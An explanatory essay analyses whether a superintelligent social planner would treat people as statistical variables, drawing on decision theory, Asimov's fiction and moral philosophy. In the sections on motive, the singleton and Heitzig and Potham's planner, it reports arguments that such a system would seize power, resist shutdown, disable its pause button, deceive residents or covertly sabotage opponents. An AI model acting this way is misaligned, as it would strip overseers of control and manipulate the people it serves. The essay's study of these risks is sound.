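# Would superintelligent agents treat humans as variables in social planning?

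## What does the claim say, and what does it assume?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed for decades what might follow if a machine surpassed humans in almost every kind of thinking. One fear is that such a machine would plan a society the way an engineer tunes a chemical plant, treating people as uncertain inputs to estimate and adjust along with everything else.

Suppose that one AI system sets a city's rents, allocates its flats, matches residents to jobs and runs the buses. It plans a new district beside a factory that needs staff, and offers 10,000 households a flat there. The system cannot tell how any particular household will answer, but it estimates from earlier offers that each has a 70 per cent chance of accepting. If the households decide independently, it can expect about 7,000 acceptances, with a 95 per cent chance that the total will be within about 90 of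 that number. It can then plan school places and bus timetables accordingly. If the decisions were even slightly correlated, say by 0.01 between any two households, the margin would grow tenfold, to about 900, so the system would also have reason to study how residents influence each other.

If 7,000 is too few, the system can raise the figure by lowering rents in the new district, running fewer buses in the old one, or tailoring messages to each household. A family's reasons for staying, such as a grandmother who lives nearby, affect the calculation only to the extent that they change the 70 per cent.

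### The terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Later writers often compare the system with groups of people. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building such systems, requires a superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise in generality, quality, speed or some other measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The comparison with groups matters here because societies already plan through ministries, firms and markets, and a machine that could outthink one clever official would not necessarily outplan all of those together.

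An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. A superintelligence need not be an agent. Aguirre treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties that a designer can combine or keep apart. For example, a system that only answered a mayor's questions could know more about the city than any person and still leave every decision to the mayor.

The remaining terms come from mathematics and economics. An objective function is the rule that scores outcomes, and an optimiser tries to make the score as high as possible. In the city example, the function might reward output and penalise commuting time. A stochastic variable is an uncertain quantity with probabilities assigned to its possible values, such as the number of households that accept. In economics, a social planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses policies for a whole society to maximise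 a stated measure of welfare. Economists use this figure as a benchmark for what markets or governments achieve.

If a is a plan, X is the residents' responses and U is the objective function, the planner looks for the plan that maximizes E[U(a, X)]. E is the average over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability under that plan, P(X | a). Residents enter the problem through X. Much of the dispute depends on the separate question of whether they also enter through U.

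### Six premises

The argument has no standard statement. The version below is a reconstruction that arranges steps different writers defend separately. Few of those writers would accept every step.

1. Speed: the system thinks far faster than people do.
2. Whole-society optimisation: it can choose policies for all parts of a society jointly, taking their interactions into account.
3. Foresight: it can foresee the long-run effects of those policies.
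4. Representation: its best plan represents people as random quantities.
5. Motive: it has a reason to carry the plan out.
6. Power: it has the power or the authority to do so.

Speed, whole-society optimisation and foresight are abilities, and a system could have all three without ever planning anyone's life. Representation concerns the system's method. Motive concerns what the system would do, and power concerns what people could stop it from doing.

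The full fear requires all six premises to be true, and each added premise makes it less likely. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all six together about a 26% chance. Each estimate has to assume the earlier premises because they can affect the later ones. For example, a system with great speed and foresight would probably find power easier to get, so anyone who accepts that it would have those abilities should rate the premise about power higher than they would on its own.

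### Three strengths of claim

People who say that a superintelligence would treat humans as variables may mean different things. The weak claim is that a superintelligent planner would model people statistically. The middle claim is that it would also steer people's behaviour to make its plan succeed. The strong claim adds that it would give people's own purposes no weight except as means to its objective. The table lists the premises each claim requires.

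| Premise | Weak claim | Middle claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | not needed | helpful | helpful |
| Whole-society optimisation | not needed | needed only if the plan covers the whole society | as for the middle claim |
| Foresight | not needed | needed as far ahead as the plan reaches | as for the middle claim |
| Representation | needed | needed | needed |
| Motive | not needed | needed | needed, with an objective that leaves people's purposes out |
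| Power | not needed | needed | needed |

The weak claim amounts to saying that X is a stochastic variable in the planner's problem, which assumes very little. A superintelligence that planned for a population would have to handle its uncertainty somehow, and probability is the standard tool. Life insurers set premiums from mortality tables without knowing when any customer will die, and transport planners treat passengers the same way.

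Under the middle claim, the planner chooses action a partly for its effect on P(X | a). Lower rents can raise that probability from 70 to 80 per cent, and so can messages that play on a particular tenant's fear of loneliness. The formula does not distinguish between them. Anyone who accepts price changes but objects to manipulation therefore needs either a rule from outside the calculation or an extra term in the objective function that penalises some ways of influencing people.

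The strong claim is about U, and the six premises as listed do not establish it. A planner could be fast, far-sighted, powerful and eager to act, but have an objective function that scores each plan by how well residents achieve what they themselves want. It would model people statistically and might steer them a good deal, yet the strong claim would be false of it. The strong claim requires a further premise, that the objective leaves out people's purposes. This can be true of a system indifferent to people, or of a benevolent one whose measure of welfare counts health and income but not a family's wish to stay in its old street.

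### Who holds which premise

Aguirre supports the speed premise, writing that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. As a bare minimum, he asks readers to imagine many AIs, each more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. The factor of 100 is illustrative, not measured, since he offers it to help readers picture something that does not yet exist.

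The same essay comes close to the premise of whole-society optimisation. Aguirre says such systems could hold enormous quantities of data "in mind" at once and could replace companies, nations or civilisation as a whole. In his most detailed example, which is smaller, an AI that merely matches or exceeds the best human experts runs a research hospital. It analyses all incoming patient data, designs treatments, manages clinical trials and schedules the staff, and it does this for several hospitals at the same time. The example shows what joint planning would look like inside an organisation, but a society, unlike a hospital, has no single management, records of its own or broadly agreed purpose.

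In *On visions of a good future for humanity*, Growiec (2026) takes an economist's approach. He writes that humanity currently has no central device for solving its optimisation problems. Individuals, firms and heads of state each optimise locally with limited information, and no one can survey all the states the world might reach. He asks what humanity as a whole wants because a superintelligence may soon be able to act on the answer. Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem is an old objection to the idea that any single system could gather the knowledge it would need. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy uses is dispersed, partly unspoken, and never available to one mind.

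Growiec describes a superintelligence as predicting future events better than people do, making better plans and carrying them out more efficiently. These are comparisons with human performance, but the foresight premise requires forecasts good enough to base a society's plans on. Growiec himself calls predicting long-term technological and civilisational change nearly impossible today, because the system that people jointly form is so complex. A machine might beat every human forecaster at this task and still do it badly. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about capability in general, writing that even if AI progress continues far beyond the human level, it does not follow that the result will be omnipotent, or that it will certainly be able to cure ageing or restore the planet's climate.

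The representation premise rests on the ordinary practice of planning under uncertainty. None of these writers states it outright, and its clearest statement comes from fiction.

Growiec gives a well-known defence of the motive premise. He argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with control over one's surroundings, especially by removing threats and accumulating resources, so a superintelligence would probably have grounds to seize control whatever its ultimate goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a review of the debate, attributes much the same reasoning to those who fear a loss of control, who expect any highly competent agent to try to acquire power and resources, avoid shutdown and shape the public story about its actions. This reasoning supports a motive to secure electricity, computers and safety from interference much more strongly than it supports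 a motive to decide who lives in which flat. Growiec allows for this difference when he suggests that an AI might at first leave people free in the areas that mattered less to it and narrow that freedom later.

Growiec also holds something close to the strong claim. He expects that a superintelligence would by default treat people instrumentally, and would do even that only if it found them useful and not a threat. He argues by analogy that people care for the animals that serve them but build their civilisation around human desires, without considering what cows would prefer, and that they also treat present AI models as tools. The analogy is imperfect because people are trying to choose what AI systems pursue, while cattle had no part in making humans. Growiec answers that developers do not know the internal goals of their own models, and he doubts that anyone will be able to shape a superintelligence's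 objective freely.

Growiec grants one exception, a system that maximised humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced that phrase in 2004 for what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Such a planner would be an exception only to the strong claim, because it could still count residents as probabilities and steer them. Growiec says he can imagine no concrete path to it, and he suspects that people would resent losing control even to a benevolent system.

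The remaining assumption is about power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives the central argument, which is that a superintelligence would be so much better at strategic planning and execution that it could outmanoeuvre any human effort to control it. Aguirre adds a peaceful route, in which people give the system power before it needs to take it. Whether people would agree to such a handover, or drift into one, is a separate dispute.

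### The singleton

Planning for a whole society also requires someone able to impose a single plan. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls a world order that meets this condition a singleton. It has a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if no other entity were strong enough to thwart it. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could also be one, as could a moral code that spread everywhere and whose followers enforced it on one another.

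Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long growth of social organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international bodies, and to technologies such as surveillance that might make central control easier. He also notes that cryptography could make such control harder, and he calls the question open. Growiec expects a single dominant AI because the first superhuman model could copy its code almost instantly onto computers connected to the internet and entrench itself before a rival appeared. He acknowledges that some experts worry more about a world with several powerful systems. The power premise would be hard to satisfy fully in that world, because each planner would face others whose moves it could neither dictate nor safely treat as a statistical average.

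A singleton could hold supreme power without planning housing at all, so the idea supports the argument less than it may seem to. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would micromanage. It could contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and remain almost undetectable in its inhabitants' daily lives.

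Bostrom's account of the dangers applies more directly to a planner that does intervene. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, and the example of better-run societies may prompt reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, because there would be no other states. If its model of the population were wrong, there would be no society outside its control whose example could reveal the error. He suggests that a good singleton might reduce this hazard by deliberately keeping different societies going within its borders.

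### Earlier versions of the idea

People wanted to run society as an engineering problem long before computers existed. In the early nineteenth century, Henri de Saint-Simon wanted scientists and industrialists to direct public affairs. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1921 that engineers could run industry better than its owners. During the Depression, the Technocracy movement in North America proposed to replace money with units of energy and let technical experts balance production against consumption across the continent. These schemes assume that a whole society can be optimised, with human experts as the planners.

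The claim takes its statistical treatment of people from Isaac Asimov's fiction. In his *Foundation* stories, first published in 1942, the mathematician Hari Seldon founds psychohistory, a science that forecasts the behaviour of enormous populations but not of individuals. Physicists can similarly predict the pressure of a gas but not the path of one molecule. Psychohistory requires that the population be very large and that it not know the forecasts, since people who knew them might act differently.

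His short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when the Earth has four regions and a computer called a Machine manages the economy of each. When small inefficiencies appear, Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that opponents of the Machines are disobeying instructions in order to discredit them, and he proposes to suppress their movement. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that suppression will not work. The Machines already estimate how much disobedience will occur and in what direction, and correct for it. They caused the inefficiencies on purpose, to slightly damage their opponents' careers and companies, and they conceal this because people who knew would resist.

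Asimov's Machines fit the weak and middle claims exactly, because they treat a political movement as a predictable deviation and quietly move its members out of the way. The strong claim fits less well, because the Machines act to protect humanity, and people under them enjoy peace and plenty. But the Machines give no weight to Byerley's wish that people should keep a say in their own future, so a reader who regards self-government as one of people's purposes could say that the strong claim holds too.

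The closest academic version of the whole argument is a warning in Helbing's *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015). Helbing reports that "some keen strategists" hope to make society work like a perfect machine. In their scheme, a superintelligent machine would work out the optimal solution to a problem and then implement it by punishment, manipulation or both. He does not name the strategists, so the passage is poor evidence of how many people held the idea. He gives more evidence for the methods, citing personalised advertising, the policy of "nudging" citizens towards choices that a government prefers, and a Facebook experiment that tried to alter its users' moods.

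Helbing compares such a machine to the "wise king" of older political thought, and considers the model unsuited to complex societies. He concedes that one could probably run a society by surveillance, manipulation and coercion, but he expects that it would not work well or for long. A machine's knowledge might grow more slowly than the world changes. Two identical machines in different places would receive different information and sometimes reach different conclusions, which undermines the idea that a superintelligence would find the one right plan. A planner that pushed people towards the same behaviour would also reduce the social and cultural diversity that he thinks innovation and resilience depend on. He likens the result to an ecosystem that loses its species and may collapse. This comparison and his appeal to the fate of totalitarian regimes are analogies, and he does not test them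 against a planner of superhuman ability.

Helbing worries most that people may be tempted to apply such machines to society at large because they look powerful. Powerful tools attract people who seek power, including criminals and extremists. He expects that some ambitious people would try the scheme despite its flaws and, in desperation, take drastic measures to make it succeed. He also expects pressure on minorities, because planners tend to see them as a source of needless complexity.

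## How does a planning system represent people, and when does that wrong them?

The usual model for planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, in which one agent acts and the world responds according to fixed probabilities.

### People as part of the environment

A Markov decision process has five parts:

- states, the situations the world can be in, such as the number of empty flats and the current rents;
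- actions, the things the agent can do in each state;
- transition probabilities, written p(s' | s, a), the chance that the world moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward, a number the agent receives after each step;
- a discount γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards.

The agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + …. If the yearly discount γ is 0.9, a reward ten years away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward today.

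This list has no separate place for people. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. In one example, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office and can either search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. The office workers appear only as the expected number of cans the robot gets while waiting. The chapter also suggests giving a robot a negative reward when somebody yells at it, so a person's anger is also represented as a number. A footnote explains that "agent" and "environment" replace the engineers' terms "controller" and "plant", where "plant" means the system being controlled.

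Suppose the planner in the city example has to find enough workers for the new factory. It assigns a value of 50 to a staffed factory and 30 to an understaffed one, counting all later rewards. If it does nothing, the factory has a 60 per cent chance of being staffed next year, so doing nothing is worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30) = 37.8. A rent cut that costs 2 and raises the chance to 70 per cent is worth 37.6. A campaign of tailored messages that has the same effect and costs 0.1 is worth 39.5, so the planner sends the messages. Information about the residents enters this calculation only through the 60 and 70 per cent probabilities.

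These probabilities describe the planner's information and don't imply that people behave randomly. Sutton and Barto write that the boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. A family that decided years ago never to leave its street still enters the sum as a 70 per cent chance of moving if the planner cannot tell it from its neighbours. Better information would change that probability.

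In this model, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the city broke a promise to tenants last year and they remember it, a state that lists only rents and vacancies will give the wrong probabilities.

### People as players

A Markov game models planning with several agents, each able to adapt to the others. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 (Farina, 2024, *Markov (aka stochastic) games*). Each agent has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on what all of them do. In the city, the households would have their own aims and would choose based partly on what the planner and their neighbours were doing.

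Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls the Markov decision process a "solipsistic view" because other agents can appear in it only as parts of the environment with fixed behaviour. In such a process there is always a best policy that takes the same action whenever it is in the same state, but in a Markov game the best policy may have to be random. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices.

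Littman tested the difference with a game of football on a grid of 20 squares. He trained one program against an opponent that moved at random, using a standard method that took no account of the opponent's moves. The program won 99.4 per cent of its completed games against such an opponent, but only 26.1 per cent against a program he had written by hand. When he stopped it from learning and trained a new challenger to beat it, the original program did not win a single game. Two programs that assumed an opponent would make the most damaging reply won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent of their games against challengers trained in the same way. The results show that a program that treats others as fixed can look nearly perfect until somebody starts to adapt, although the game is tiny and its players' interests are completely opposed, which is not usually true of residents and planners.

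How a planner can model people depends on how settled their habits are. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that when everyone else follows an unchanging policy, an agent can treat them as part of its environment and solve an ordinary Markov decision process. Commuters who take the same bus every morning nearly fit this model, but tenants who compare notes on the planner's offers don't, because their behaviour changes as they learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, adds that such changes come from a structured learning process rather than from easily approximated noise. A planner that knew exactly how residents learn could restore fixed probabilities by adding their memories to the state, but the state would then be enormous.

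A superintelligence could use either model. Using the Markov game would not guarantee that it treats people better, because it could track what they want and believe in order to exploit them, as a poker player does to take opponents' money.

### A formula for imperfect choice

To fill in the probabilities, a planner needs some account of how people choose. The most common one in AI research assumes that people usually pick what is better for them but make mistakes, more often when the options are close. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the formula, which in simplified form is

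P(c) = exp(β·u(c)) / Σ exp(β·u(c'))

Here u(c) is how good option c is for the person, and the sum runs over all the options. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, the person almost always chooses the best option. Researchers call the model noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational after a formula in physics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that economists call it the multinomial logit. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decision-making in the method that trains chatbots on people's comparisons of their answers.

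When a household can either move or stay, the chance that it moves is 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much better moving is for the household. A 70 per cent chance corresponds to βΔ of about 0.85, and an 80 per cent chance to about 1.39. The planner can raise the chance from 70 to 80 per cent by making the new flat better or, equally well, by making the old flat worse, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two options.

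It can also change β. Doubling β, say by explaining the offer clearly, would raise acceptances from 70 to about 84 per cent, because more of the households that would gain by moving would realize it. But if the offer were bad and only 30 per cent would accept it, halving β would raise acceptances to about 40 per cent, so a planner whose only goal was acceptances would have a reason to confuse people.

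The planner can also use the formula in reverse, to infer what people want from what they do. Suppose it thinks households are equally likely to all like the new district or all dislike it, and that each household accepts with probability 0.7 if they like it and 0.3 if they don't. If three households decide independently and all accept, the probability that households like the district rises from 50 to about 93 per cent. Jeon and co-authors apply the same reasoning to a person who panics and switches off a robot. Because the person could have done nothing, the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do was bad. In the planner's problem, E[U(a, X)], the formula normally helps predict people's responses, X. Used in reverse, it can also help specify the objective, U, and only this use lets what people want affect what counts as a good plan.

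One weakness of this inference is that behaviour reveals only the product βΔ. A 70 per cent acceptance rate could therefore mean that people care a great deal and choose carelessly, or care little and choose carefully. It could even mean that they prefer to stay and reliably choose the worse option, since β and Δ would then both be negative and their product still positive. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simpler explanations does not exclude this absurd reading, so excluding it requires evidence or assumptions from outside the data.

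Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that human errors follow patterns. People fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they answer differently when the same choice is worded differently. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that the simple formula could approximate many known biases if the system estimated β from the person's behaviour rather than assuming it. A single adjustable number may therefore account for more human error than the critics suggest.

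It is a weaker reply to their deeper complaint, which is that people act for reasons that a utility number does not record. The family whose grandmother lives nearby has a low u for moving. A planner that had only the number might raise the subsidy, but one that also had the reason could offer the grandmother a flat too. A more detailed model would serve this family better, so how much a planner models people is a poor measure of how much it wrongs them.

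### Why totals can be predictable

A planner often needs only a good estimate of the total. If 1,000 households each adopt a scheme with probability 0.7, the expected number of adopters is 700. If the households decide independently, the standard deviation, or typical distance from that number, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3, about 14.5.

If every pair of households has a correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the households were independent, where n is the number of households. With 1,000 households and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 100.9 times as large, and the standard deviation rises to about 146. The average across the 1,000 households then varies about as much as the average across ten independent ones.

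A larger population does not help when households are correlated. If a million households were independent, the standard deviation would be under 0.05 per cent of the population, but with a correlation of 0.1 it would stay at about 14.5 per cent, however many households joined. For the same reason, insurers can cover house fires across a country more easily than a flood that hits every house in a valley.

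A correlation usually has a cause, and the planner may be able to find it. Suppose a rumour about damp in the new buildings has an even chance of spreading, and each household adopts with probability 0.555 if it spreads and 0.845 if it does not. Before anyone knows whether the rumour has spread, this gives a correlation of almost exactly 0.1. Once the planner knows, the standard deviation of the total falls back to between 11 and 16. So the total of many unpredictable choices is predictable only when the choices are uncorrelated or the planner can observe the cause of the correlation.

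### A planner that counts people's options

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed a planner that models people as decision-makers who make mistakes. Its objective is their power, meaning each person's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals.

The planner lists many goals a person might have, such as reaching a certain place, without trying to learn which of them the person wants. It estimates the probability that the person would succeed at each goal if they pursued it. The estimate allows for habit, social norms and mistakes, and uses the noisily rational formula for deliberate choices. To calculate the person's power in bits, the planner squares each probability, adds up the squares and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can reach any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power, and someone who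 can reach only one has none. Squaring makes reliable options count for more, so two certain options score higher than four that each succeed half the time.

When the planner combines people's scores, it gives extra weight to those with little power. In the basic setting, cutting one person from two options to one lowers the combined score by more than the planner could raise it by giving any number of new options to someone who already has two. The paper calls this protecting a person's last binary choice.

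In a large population, the protection is weaker than it sounds. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which derives the objective from a list of axioms, shows that the guarantee holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with two options each, where ξ is the setting for inequality aversion. At the basic setting of 1, that is one person, so the loss would be outweighed if two neighbours each went from two options to more than four. To protect one household against gains to 9,999 others, ξ would have to be at least 13.3.

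Heitzig and Potham tried the method in a small simulated world with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. The human wanted to reach a particular square, but the robot had no information about which one. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The experiment is a proof of concept, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people.

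The analysis of other simple cases is mostly encouraging. The planner would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible step, and it would make binding promises because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would also avoid giving people too many choices. For a person with a β of 2, the best menu has about six options.

However, the planner might mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them reach more goals. For instance, it might tell each household that its neighbours had agreed to cooperate. It would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help for good. If it calculated that its help was valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. The design is therefore a counterexample to the idea that statistical planning implies the strong claim, but it fits the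 middle claim well.

The score also does not depend on which goals a person cares about most. If a family could live in its old street or one new one, and the planner closed off the old street but opened three more new ones, the family's score would rise from 1 bit to 2. The family might think it had lost everything it cared about. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course between their planner and an assistance game, a design in which an AI tries to learn a person's true goals as it helps. The planner would start out ignorant of people's goals and gradually give more weight to the ones they seem to have. That would help the family, but it would rely on the fallible inference from behaviour that the original design avoids.

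### When a model becomes a wrong

The complaint that a planner treats people as things usually starts from Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". *Never Merely as a Means*, an article on the role of consent in Kant's ethics, stresses that the formula does not forbid using people as means. Passengers use bus drivers to get to work, and a planner does nothing worse just by counting on 7,000 households to fill a factory's jobs.

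Philosophers disagree about what "merely" adds. Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard ask whether a person could agree to how they are being treated. People cannot agree to being deceived, because they do not know it is happening, or to being coerced, because their answer makes no difference. This test separates two actions that looked alike in the planner's calculations. A rent cut still works when the city announces its purpose, but a message designed to exploit a tenant's loneliness would probably stop working if it came with an explanation. Asimov's Machines hide their interference because people would resist it, so they also fail the test.

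Some Kantians think this focuses on the less important half of the formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, they care far more about what it is to treat people as ends in themselves. On that view, an entirely honest planner could still wrong the family in the old street if its objective did not account for what the family was trying to do.

P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" locates the problem in how people relate to each other. People ordinarily respond to each other with gratitude, resentment and forgiveness, which presuppose that the other person can answer for what they do. We may suspend those responses towards someone who is severely disturbed or very young, and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude. In Paul Russell's summary, we then see the person as an object of social policy and not as someone to reason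 with. According to Open University teaching material on the essay, some kinds of interaction are impossible without those responses. Strawson's example is that we can talk and even negotiate with such a person, but can at most pretend to reason with them.

This fits a planner that chooses every sentence for its effect on P(X | a). It might give a tenant an excellent argument for moving, but it would have given a bad one if that worked better, and it could not treat anything the tenant said in reply as a reason to change the plan's aim. Strawson did not think the objective attitude was always wrong. He thought we can take it towards ordinary adults for a while, including as an aid to policy, but that human beings cannot keep it up for long or adopt it completely. A human official who works with spreadsheets all day still goes home to people who argue back. An artificial planner might have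 no such limit unless its designers built one in.

John Rawls raised a different objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and it applies even to a planner that gives full weight to what everyone wants. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarians, who judge a policy by the total welfare it produces, extend this reasoning to a whole society as if it were one person. Suppose a plan makes 9,000 households better off by 1 unit each and 1,000 worse off by 5. The total rises by 4,000, so a planner that maximises the total will adopt it. The others' gains do not compensate the 1,000. The planner included their purposes in its objective function, so the strong claim is false of this planner. But it let other households' gains outweigh their losses, and they can still say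 that it wronged them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a worry like Rawls's in AI research. They argue against adding up everyone's preferences and in favour of norms that the people affected could agree on, partly because this respects "the individuality of persons". The extra weight that Heitzig and Potham give to people with few options partly addresses Rawls's worry. It makes some sacrifices much harder to justify, but large enough gains to others can still outweigh them unless the weight is set high.

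James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments formed simplified pictures of society and then changed society to match them. To tax and conscript people, officials needed to count and locate them, so they imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. Scott calls this making a society legible. In Tanzania in the 1970s, the government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often by force, partly because scattered farmers were hard to administer and serve. A planner that finds some households hard to predict has a similar incentive to change how people live, since it can improve its forecasts by making the households more alike.

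Scott argued that the disasters required record-keeping combined with great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a public too weak to resist. Many decent countries have census tables and land registers but not the other three conditions.

### Epidemiologists and central banks

Defenders of statistical planning can point out that respectable institutions already treat people this way. A basic epidemic model divides a population into those who can catch a disease, those who have it and those who have recovered, and estimates how quickly people move from one group to the next. Central banks model household spending and raise interest rates to reduce it, knowing that some people will probably lose their jobs. Both satisfy the weak claim, and the banks plainly satisfy the middle claim too. If such planning is acceptable, it is hard to see why a machine would wrong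 people by using the same equations.

A superintelligent planner could use the same equations as a central bank, but the institutions around them might be missing. One of these is consent, although it rarely means that each person agrees. A central bank doesn't ask each borrower before it raises rates, but the legislature sets the bank's goals, and voters can replace the legislature. More intimate interventions require more specific consent, so a doctor normally needs the patient's agreement to vaccinate even when the vaccination campaign is based on a population model. The Facebook experiment on users' moods that Helbing cites looks worse than a rate rise largely because users did not know that anyone was trying to change how they felt.

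People also need to be able to contest a decision. Central banks publish forecasts and explain their votes, and outside economists criticize both. A tenant who learns only that moving her would raise the city's score by 0.3 per cent has no reasoning to dispute. She needs to know what the planner assumed about her, and someone has to be able to correct it. Contesting a decision is harder when the planner is superintelligent, because its actual reasons might be too complicated for anyone to check and a simplified explanation might misstate them.

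Accountability requires that someone answer for the result and that others can remove that person. Central bankers testify before parliaments and serve fixed terms, but many countries deliberately shield them from dismissal over a single unpopular decision, so they are only partly accountable. Heitzig and Potham's planner would do badly on accountability in the cases where it disabled its own pause button, however much it expanded people's options.

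Public health has also failed on all these points. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the untreated disease. Officials lied to the men about their condition and the study's purpose, and withheld penicillin from them after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. The men could not object to a study whose purpose they did not know, and it ended only after a whistleblower went to the press. Officials wronged the men by how they treated them to obtain statistics, and the wrong would have been just as great if the statistics had been useful.

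These tests explain most of the difference between a central bank and the planner people fear, but they do not replace limits on what a plan may do to a minority. A majority could authorise the plan that harms 1,000 households, hear the households' objections in full and hold a named official responsible, and Rawls's complaint would still apply.

### The consequentialist reply

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, may find much of this misplaced, because treating people as numbers can be the only way to give each of them equal weight. A health service might save 200 more lives by allocating ambulances with a statistical model than by considering each caller's story. The people who would die without the model are persons too, even though no one can name them in advance, and they would have a strong complaint against anyone who rejected it because it felt cold.

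Consequentialists also have an answer to Rawls. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. In the example above, that person would accept because a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 5 give an expected gain of 0.4. Rawls replied that people choosing the basic rules of their society, with no second chance, would protect the worst-off position rather than gamble like this. They disagree about how much risk a reasonable person would take in such a choice, which arithmetic alone cannot settle.

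Even tests that sound Kantian may permit more than their supporters expect. Kerstein (2023), in *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, discusses Ronald Green's proposal that we use people merely as means only when we use them in ways they could not impartially accept. Kerstein observes that some might say a healthy person could impartially accept losing his life so that five others could live. Most people recoil from that conclusion, which suggests that either the test is too weak or their reaction is unreliable.

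Strawson's defence of holding each other responsible may not count against consequentialism, since McGeer (2014) reads it as "avowedly consequentialist". On that reading, a planner that cared about results would have grounds to reason with people and not merely manage them. It would also have practical grounds to seek consent and allow challenges, because objections often reveal mistakes.

Those practical grounds would weaken as the planner improved. Two imaginary cities have the same homes, incomes and health. In one, residents argued for a year over where to build. In the other, a planner correctly predicted what residents would have decided and built it at once. A consequentialist who counts only homes, incomes and health has to prefer the second city because it saved a year. A consequentialist who also counts running one's own affairs as part of a good life can prefer the first, but a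 planner with that objective would have to leave people some decisions it could make better.

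## How much would faster thinking help in planning human affairs?

How much faster thinking helps a planner depends on how much of its work is thinking and how much is waiting. The planner that correctly predicted its residents' decision saved them a year of argument, but it could not have made the concrete set sooner.

### The case for speed

Bostrom calls a system a speed superintelligence if it can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of his chapter on the subject, reports his claim that digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A system that thought a million times faster than a person would do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds.

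The comparison exaggerates the speed advantage, because a neuron does more each time it fires than a transistor does each time it switches. Scientists have not agreed on how many transistors it would take to simulate whether one neuron fires. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building such systems, argues that the shortest possible chain of steps is probably not much longer than a thousand. A chain of a thousand steps would reduce the advantage from a factor of ten million to a factor of ten thousand.

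Software is also easy to copy. Each copy could start with everything its predecessors had learned, as an essay on the website Edge points out, whereas a new human official needs years of training. If 10,000 households applied to a city, it could give each application to a separate copy and finish them all in the time that one takes. Copies help less when each step of the reasoning depends on the one before, and they must spend some effort keeping each other informed.

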